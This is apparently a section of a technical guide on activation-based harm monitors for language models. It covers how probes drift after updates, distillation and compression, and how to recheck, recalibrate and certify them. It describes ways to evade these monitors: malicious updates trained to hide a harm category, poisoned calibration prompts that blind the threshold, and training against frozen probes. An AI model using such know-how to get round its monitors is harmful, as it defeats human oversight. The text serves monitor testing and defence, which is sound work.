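A developer could compare the old and new models' harm directions instead of testing the old probe on the new model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured both the angle between the directions and the old probe's performance. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with a chat version and a distilled version of each. DeepSeek had trained the distilled versions on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

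The harm direction rotated by 17° to 35°, while the AUROC of the unchanged probe moved by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from OR-Bench, an independent benchmark. The angle of rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

A 30° rotation should have only a small effect. If the harmful and benign hidden states form equal round clouds, a score that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.89. On the distilled models, the old probes kept even more of the separation than this formula predicts, probably because a probe responds only to movement along its weight vector, so rotation in other directions doesn't affect the score.

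Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so the rotation reflects a general change in the model and isn't evidence that training specifically altered how it represents harm.

The thresholds again did worse than the rankings. At the default probability cutoff of 0.5, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos trained the probes on only 450 prompts and ran the chat models without their chat templates, so the results may differ in normal use.

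A larger rotation can greatly reduce a direction's detection rate at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, applied difference-in-means directions from small base models to their chat versions. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.2 families, the direction rotated by 17° to 39° between the base and chat models, and the base model's direction had an AUROC within 0.010 of the chat model's own. In Gemma 3, the rotation was 73°. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the chat model's, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1%. A very large angle is therefore a good reason to doubt that the old direction still works, although a small angle doesn't show that it does.

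Sampling noise makes these comparisons harder to interpret, because two estimates of a direction can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a hidden state has 100 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful and benign averages are 3 apart. A researcher estimates the direction between those averages twice on the same model, using 100 new prompts of each kind each time. The squared length of the true difference is 9, and noise adds about 2 × 100/100 = 2 to the squared length of each estimate. The expected cosine between the two estimates is therefore roughly 9/(9 + 2) = 0.82, which is an angle of about 35°.

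Using the same prompts on both models can inflate the cosine similarity between their directions. If a researcher labels prompts at random and computes a "harm" direction in a model and in its quantised copy, the two meaningless directions will be nearly identical, because the models compute nearly identical hidden states. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that a cosine supports a claim of preservation only if it clearly exceeds what shared estimation errors would produce. One study reported a cosine of 0.996 for the refusal direction after quantisation, but didn't report how many prompts it used or how often attacks succeeded on the quantised model. Varshney argues that readers can't evaluate such a number, but doesn't claim that the study's conclusion is false.

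Other similarity measures have the same weakness. The false-positive rate tripled between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B, even though a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange the same prompts was at least 0.993 at every layer. A value of 1 means the arrangements are identical up to rotation and scale.

### Checking and repairing a frozen score

#### A check that needs only benign prompts

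The simplest check is to run the stored benign prompts that set the original threshold through the updated model and count how many the score now flags. This requires no new labels, but with 1,000 prompts the count is imprecise. If the true flag rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the count could plausibly range from 12 to 29.

Shire and Kim also tested a check that uses all the benign scores. It takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ before and after the update and, treating them as normally distributed, estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed at the threshold T:

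estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)]

For the half-standard-deviation shift above, this gives 3.4. The check raises a warning if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The table compares this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase.

| Check | Failed thresholds it flagged | Sound thresholds it passed |
|---|---|---|
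| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Counting flagged benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimated change in the false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| General test for any change in the benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting and estimating work about equally well. The general test is too sensitive, because benign scores can change without many crossing the threshold.

#### Resetting the threshold

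If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold using the updated model's scores for the same benign prompts. In the first phase, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The prompts must come from the same population as before, and the developer must have kept their text, since the old scores can't be converted.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but may not restore the detection rate. For Mistral 7B, detection on one dataset was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the reset. Detection could fall further if an update weakens the harm signal. Shire and Kim report that Varshney found, on constructed scores, that refitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

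The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest on the updated model. Those ten used up the whole 1% allowance, so the new threshold was higher than every benign prompt's score. Detection fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for a stored set. One method sets the new threshold so that the system flags the same share of traffic as before. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic during the update, the method raises the threshold to keep the flagged share constant, even though there are more harmful prompts to catch. On one dataset, this left detection at only 20% to 23%.

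Recomputing the probe's standardisation values on traffic also failed, giving a false-positive rate 5 to 24 times its target. The original values came from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but traffic is mostly benign, so centring on it raises the benign scores.

#### Realigning the activations

When the ranking has deteriorated, a new threshold is not enough. Activation realignment tries to undo the update's effect on the hidden states. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and chooses a matrix A that minimises

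Σ |A·h_new(x) − h_old(x)|²

The old probe then scores A·h_new instead of h_new. Without the old model or its saved hidden states for those prompts, this is impossible.

Duan tried realignment on 216 probes. Of these, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met a lenient criterion for success, which was to regain half the lost AUROC or end above 0.70. Typical results were much better. Probes for private information started at an AUROC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Realignment with mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse. In a separate test, probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The realignment and retraining results suggest that fine-tuning moved the information without destroying it.

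Realignment does not reliably repair the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two versions of realignment, one using standard regression and one limited to rotations and reflections. They ran 27 tests of each, nine of them on models they had fine-tuned themselves. The false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests of the regression version and in 13 tests of the restricted version. Developers should therefore set a new threshold after realigning a score.

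### Mapping a score to an unrelated model

Realignment between two versions of a model works with hidden states that are already similar. For unrelated models, Bakker and Louizos avoid comparing hidden states directly. They choose several hundred anchor prompts, run them through both models, and describe each new prompt by its angles to the anchors:

r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

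Here g(x) joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. The result has k numbers, whatever the model's width or depth. The swap of positions in the example affects the prompt and the anchors equally, so every angle stays the same. A probe trained on one model's angles can score another's if the two models arrange the prompts in similar ways.

In the safety test, each model answered 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The probes read hidden states from the answers, so they are meant to detect a harmful outcome. The researchers moved probes among six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and then to three models from other families. For each move, they chose the source probe that had worked best on the other source models, without using labels from the target model.

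| Where the probe was used | AUROC, BeaverTails | AUROC, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model, ordinary hidden states | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Its own model, angles to anchors | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another of the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Using angles reduces performance slightly on the original model, and moving the probe to another model in the group reduces it more. Results on new families range from good to barely better than guessing. The BeaverTails figures for those families are imprecise because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the answers were unsafe.

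Moving the probes reduces detection at a fixed false-positive rate more than it reduces AUROC. When the probes had to predict the correct answer to a question about whether the model's own BeaverTails response was safe, moving them lowered AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840 and detection at a 10% false-positive rate from 82.2% to 60.5%. Most products need a false-positive rate much lower than 10%.

A new model may still contain the relevant information when a transferred probe fails. On gpt-oss-20b, transferred probes for whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of 0.524, but probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. A developer needs labelled examples from the new model to detect such a failure, so transfer saves less labelling than it first appears to.

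Anchors may be more useful for updates. When the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals, the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10, while that of anchored probes fell by at most 0.042 on the 3B model and 0.012 on the 7B model. The comparison somewhat favours the anchored probes, because they combined six layers, while the figure for ordinary probes is an average over six separate layers. A developer should compare anchored probes with an ordinary probe at a well-chosen layer.

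### Repeating the recipe from scratch

Fitting a new direction on the new model is the most reliable option when the developer has labelled prompts. Llorente-Saguer did this for 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They were the base, chat and "abliterated" versions from each of the four families mentioned earlier, where "abliterated" means with the refusal direction removed. Each fit used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca. For each number in the hidden state, the score used the highest value across the prompt's tokens.

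| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Direction optimised for ranking | 0.982 | 79.7% |

The optimised direction had an AUROC of at least 0.970 on every model. Removing refusal changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003, which supports the view that recognising harm is distinct from declining to help. Additional tests applied the recipe to Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

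All 12 models received the same prompts, so the consistency across models doesn't rule out a shared shortcut. AdvBench requests end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so Llorente-Saguer deleted final punctuation to remove that shortcut. The evaluation also included XSTest's safe prompts and two more harmful datasets, which makes a simple shortcut less likely. But all the prompts were single English messages without jailbreak wrappers. The detection rates also use thresholds chosen from the evaluation scores, so a threshold fixed in advance may do worse.

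Small changes to the extraction method produce very different directions. In the same layer of the same chat model, taking the maximum over tokens and reading only the last token gave directions about 73° apart, though each separated harmful from benign prompts well. A developer comparing old and new directions has to keep the tokens, template and layer the same, or the comparison will measure the change in method.

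### Checks to run after each update

Before an update, the developer should save the text of at least 1,000 benign prompts from the product's normal traffic, a separate benign test set, and labelled harmful prompts for each kind of harm the monitor covers. If realignment might be needed, the old model's hidden states for a set of unlabelled prompts should be saved too. After the update:

1. Compare everything that affects the hidden states, including the tokeniser, the chat template, the default system prompt and the numerical precision. Three of the updates in Shire and Kim's second phase changed the text the model received as well as its weights.
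2. Score the stored benign prompts with the old threshold. Count the flags, compute the estimated change in the false-positive rate, and investigate if either has doubled or halved. Report benign prompts that sound harmful separately, since an overall rate can hide a large rise among them.
3. Score the harmful prompts and compare the detection rate for each kind of harm with its value before the update. Benign prompts can't reveal a problem limited to one category. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three target categories, three of five attempts got past both the AUROC rule and the estimated-change check. A test with 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category caught all three, though the researchers designed it after seeing the attacks and didn't test an attacker who knew about it.
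4. If the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold on the stored benign prompts, using the ranked rule if the developer needs a stated confidence level. Read the highest-scoring prompts first, in case any are harmful. Then measure the false-positive rate on the separate benign set.
5. If detection at the new threshold is too low, try realignment or fit a new probe. Either one requires a new threshold and another run of the tests in steps 2 and 3.
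6. If the score is supposed to predict refusals or harmful outcomes, generate new responses from the updated model and label them, because a probe for harmful intent can pass every earlier check on a model that no longer refuses.

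## Stating what the score certifies about a prompt or a model

A developer who certifies a safety score promises that some error rate stays below a limit. The promise has four parts: a property, such as harmful prompts that the alarm fails to flag; a population, which is the pool of prompts the test cases came from; a bound on the error rate at a stated confidence level; and the assumptions that connect the test to the population. These assumptions are usually that the developer drew the cases independently and fixed the threshold before looking at them.

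The developer can bound how often the alarm is wrong over many requests of a given kind. Such a promise never covers a single prompt, because a particular request is either harmful or harmless, whatever its score.

### Eight things to specify

Gao tested certified thresholds on four tasks and argues that a monitor's result has no definite meaning until the developer fills in eight fields. The table explains each field and gives the entries for one of those tasks, detecting whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

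| Field | What the developer specifies | Entry for the hidden-instruction task |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property the score should predict | The agent carries out the attacker's instruction |
| Available information | What a monitor without activations may read at the same moment | Everything visible up to and including the tool's output |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same, so that none appears in both training and test data | The user's task, for a fixed model and fixed settings |
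| Timing | When the system reads the score | Before the agent's first step after the tool's output |
| Unit | What counts as one case when an alarm goes off | One security case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The monitor that activations have to beat | Word frequencies, details of the tool and application, and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Calibration | The data and the rule that set the threshold | The highest safe-attempt scores from 100 separate cases, with the ranked rule |
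| Cost | Delay, memory, reviewers' time and the harm done by wrong interventions | False alarms and detections only |

Changing an entry changes the claim, and applying the old result to the new claim requires a further assumption. For example, a developer whose agent tries each task once can't reuse an error rate that Gao measured over ten attempts.

Two of the fields don't affect the error rate. The comparator shows whether the developer needed activations, and the cost field shows whether the alarm is worth running. Gao covered only a small part of the cost field. Reading the activations added no detectable delay for single requests, but the study did not measure reviewers' time or the effect of blocking an agent.

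The list has no separate field for the judge that labels the cases. Because results can depend heavily on the judge, a developer should name it under the target.

### Three levels of claim

Gao also ranks claims by the evidence they need:

1. **The signal is readable.** A probe that the developer fixed during development ranks new cases well.
2. **The signal adds predictive value.** Using activations improves on a competitive monitor that has the same information at the same moment, and the confidence interval for the improvement lies above zero.
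3. **The signal supports an alarm policy.** The developer set the threshold on independent data and decided in advance how many test cases the study needed. On those cases, false alarms stay within the budget and detection reaches a minimum chosen beforehand, which Gao set at 80%.

None of the four tasks reached the third level.

| Task | Highest level reached | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
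| High-stakes prompts | Adds predictive value | Gao had not set the required number of test cases in advance, and detection stayed below 80%. |
| Refusal | Adds predictive value | The same two problems |
| Hidden instructions | Readable | Activations gave no clear improvement, the test had too few unsafe cases, and false alarms exceeded the 10% budget. |
| Web-task failure | Readable | The improvement could have been zero, and there were too few independent cases to set a threshold. |

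On the web task, for example, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.022 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.057), so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a useful gain.

The second level depends heavily on the comparator. For high-stakes prompts, the comparator used only the words of the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues got better results on the same kind of data by asking a large language model directly than by probing it, so a stronger comparator might remove the gain. The refusal result is more convincing in this respect because its comparator included forecasts from a language model larger than the monitored one.

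The 80% minimum is Gao's own choice. An alarm that catches 70% of harmful requests could still be useful as one safeguard among several, as long as the developer claims only 70%. No task passed, so the study shows that the rules reject weak claims but gives no example of a monitor that satisfies them.

Even the third level doesn't show that acting on the alarm helps. Gao treats that as a separate question and cites a study in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful when its warnings triggered interventions.

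### What 300 harmful prompts without a miss can show

Suppose a probe flags all 300 harmful prompts in a test. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent prompts is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 300 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

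(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the probe misses at most about 1% of such prompts. With no misses in n prompts, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Each miss raises the limit, to 1.6% for one miss in 300 prompts and 2.6% for three. This is the same calculation that required 299 benign prompts for a 1% false-positive rate, applied to harmful prompts.

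A miss-rate bound is meaningless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since an alarm that flags every prompt also has no misses.

The bound applies to the mixture of prompts as a whole. If only 15 of the 300 prompts concern chemical weapons, a perfect result on those 15 supports an upper limit of 18% for that category. A developer who wants a 1% limit for each of ten categories needs about 300 prompts in each, or about 530 in each to be 95% confident in all ten limits together.

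The bound also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample used to calculate it. A bound calculated on the familiar datasets in Wang's study could have been correct for those datasets even though the probes missed most of AdvBench. Sampling from real traffic would solve this problem, but if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding 300 harmful ones means labelling about 300,000. Most developers will have to use a benchmark or pay people to write requests, and the bound will then cover only requests from that source. No bound of this kind covers inputs or training that someone has adapted to defeat the score.

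The chance that an unflagged prompt is safe depends mostly on how rare harmful prompts are. The bound alone doesn't give that chance, though people often read it that way. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a developer could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the prompts a monitor passes are harmless, even if the monitor never flags anything.

### Rating a whole model from its activations

Some researchers use internal scores to judge models instead of prompts. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, a preprint, propose a rating meant to replace much of the red-teaming that developers do after training. It works as follows:

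1. Collect four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones, jailbreak attempts over several turns, plainly worded harmful requests, and copies of the jailbreak attempts in which a fixed refusal replaces the model's replies.
2. Run the model over each conversation without generating answers. Just before each reply, save the last token's hidden states, averaged separately over the lower, middle and upper layers.
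3. Find the few directions along which ordinary conversations vary most. The part of a hidden state that lies outside those directions shows how it departs from ordinary conversation.
4. From one turn to the next, measure the angle between the hidden state's movement and that outside part. An angle below 90° means that the conversation is moving further from the ordinary.
5. At each stage of the conversation, compare the angles for two kinds of conversation. The measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, written D here, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

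The final rating averages two ratios:

rating = ½ × D(jailbreak, ordinary) / D(plain harmful, ordinary) + ½ × lowest D(jailbreak, refusal) / highest D(jailbreak, refusal)

The first ratio sums D over the whole conversation and is high when jailbreak attempts stand out from ordinary conversation almost as clearly as open requests for harm do. The second uses the lowest and highest values across the stages, so it falls if the difference between a jailbreak and a refusal disappears at any point.

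#### How well the rating matches red-teaming

Lin and colleagues compared the rating with the average result of 21 red-teaming tests totaling more than 7,000 cases. They report strong agreement in how the two ranked over 40 models. Agreement was closest within selected subsets of the models and fell somewhat as more models were included. They don't explain how they chose the subsets, and if they chose them because the rankings agreed, the method would look better than it is.

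They also trained versions of one model towards safer or more harmful answers, and the rating's components changed along with the behaviour. This evidence is useful because it compares a model with itself. Whether the internal measure gives early warning depends on the behaviour, although they call it reliable. During training for safer answers, one component moved before the refusal rate in 74% of cases. It moved before the rate of unsafe answers in 45% of cases and after it in 48%, so it did not lead that rate overall.

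The rankings also depend more on the choice of test conversations than the description suggests. Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten models with different sets of jailbreak conversations. The average Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that about 23% of model pairs changed places when the jailbreak set changed. Changing the ordinary conversations had a similar effect. If the rating measured a fixed property of each model, the choice of conversations should matter much less.

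Llama-3 8B, in the appendix, seems to be a clear exception. Its ratios of about 0.08 and 0.24 are among the lowest in the table, yet its red-teaming results are among the best. One exception doesn't refute a correlation, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a new model will be another.

For a claim about new models, each model counts as one independent case, and 40 is a small sample. Many of the models are also related. Seven of the 36 listed in the appendix are different sizes of Qwen2.5. Lin and colleagues do not describe a test on models set aside beforehand, which a developer would need to estimate how often the rating misjudges a new model.

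A ranking also doesn't give a failure rate. The safest of 40 models may still answer many harmful requests, and the average over 21 tests can hide a nearly complete failure on one of them. Llama-2 7B, for example, scored below 8 out of 100 on one test and 100 on others.

Scoring takes less computation than red-teaming, but how much less is hard to quantify. Lin and colleagues report that it uses less than 1% of red-teaming's tokens and running time. However, they count a pass over a whole conversation as one token because the model generates nothing, even though it still has to process all the text.

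### Registering harm without refusing

A model can register harm internally and still comply, as the separation of harmfulness from refusal implies. Liu and colleagues found that probes could identify harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model answered, and that the harm-related features persisted when the model complied. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the first half of the N-GLARE rating, that a model which registers an attack internally is safer.

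Changes to a model can remove refusal and leave the harm signal largely in place. Llorente-Saguer found almost no change in harm detection after removing refusal directions, and Zhao and colleagues found the same after fine-tuning on compliant answers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests this on models whose safety had been compromised by fine-tuning on a small number of examples. A probe from the original model, applied unchanged, had an AUROC between 0.824 and 0.942, depending on the layer and the training run, while a classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.813. The harm signal clearly survived in the cases with the highest scores, but the lowest scores barely beat the word-only classifier and are weak evidence that the damaged model still represented harm beyond the wording of the prompts.

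Compression appears to cause the same problem. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, an anonymous 2026 submission, reports that a probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model without this certifying that the model still refuses. Shire and Kim, who summarise its findings and list it as under review for ICLR 2027, add that the probe flagged a smaller share of prompts at a fixed threshold under one form of pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero. So a compressed model could refuse less often, and its probe could flag fewer prompts, even when the AUROC is still good. The result has not yet been peer reviewed, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a good AUROC does not certify refusal, and the fine-tuning studies already provide some.

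A score for refusal may do better at this than a score for harm. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* studies systems that shorten a long input by encoding it as a few vectors. Under compression, refusals became less common and activation along the model's refusal direction fell. Strengthening that activation brought refusals back to nearly their original rate, which suggests that the drop helped cause the change. A developer who tracked this projection might have noticed the problem without generating any answers. However, this result covers only one kind of change, and a refusal projection can stop tracking refusals after fine-tuning.

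The second half of the N-GLARE rating partly addresses this objection because it compares jailbreaks with refusals. The underlying divergence correlated with the probability the model assigned to refusal words, at 0.54 to 0.70 depending on the layers. But because the rating averages its two halves, a strong harm signal can make up for a weak tendency to refuse. Lin and colleagues did not test the rating on compressed models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) rejects the related shortcut of inferring a compressed model's safety from its general quality.

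A score certifies even less when it is used as a training target. In the ICML 2026 study *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained against a frozen probe still gave largely harmful answers, so a better score after such training is not evidence of safer behaviour.

To certify what a model does, a developer has to collect its answers. If a named judge finds no harmful answers to 300 independent prompts from one source, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of harmful answers to prompts from that source. An internal rating could still help the developer decide which of several versions to red-team first, because a wrong ranking would waste some effort but wouldn't support a false claim.

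### A defensible claim and an overstated one

Suppose a company monitors a coding assistant for requests to write malware. It fills in Gao's fields as follows. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The prompt asks for working malware, as two trained reviewers judge it under a written policy |
| Available information | The system prompt and the user's full message |
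| Identity | One request per author, with no author shared between training and test data |
| Timing | Before the assistant starts its answer |
| Unit | One prompt |
| Comparator | A text classifier trained on the same prompts, with the same target for false positives |
| Calibration | 1,000 benign coding prompts from June traffic, with the ranked rule and a 1% target |
| Cost | No measurable delay; 20 reviewer hours a week |

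The company hires 300 people to write one malware request each from the same brief. It fixes the threshold and decides in advance that the probe must catch at least 95% of the requests. The probe catches all 300 and the text classifier catches 288. On another 1,000 benign prompts from June, the probe flags four.

A defensible statement would be, "On version 2.1 of the assistant, with its standard system prompt, the probe misses at most 1.0% of malware requests written from our brief and flags at most 0.9% of benign coding prompts like those in our June traffic. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. We have not tested requests designed to avoid the probe, and we have not measured whether the assistant refuses the requests that the probe flags."

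**Overstated:** "Our probe detects harmful prompts with 99% accuracy. Any prompt it passes is safe, and the assistant will refuse dangerous requests."

| Overstated wording | Problem | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| "detects harmful prompts" | The test covered malware requests from one brief. | Separate tests for each other kind of harm and each other source of prompts |
| "99% accuracy" | The company has turned a limit on the miss rate into a measured accuracy. | Both error rates, with their limits and the share of prompts that are harmful |
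| "Any prompt it passes is safe" | A 1% miss rate would let through 100 of every 10,000 malware requests. | No finite test can support the word "any". |
| "the assistant will refuse dangerous requests" | The labels describe prompts, and the company collected no answers. | Answers from version 2.1 to a defined set of requests, labelled by a named judge |
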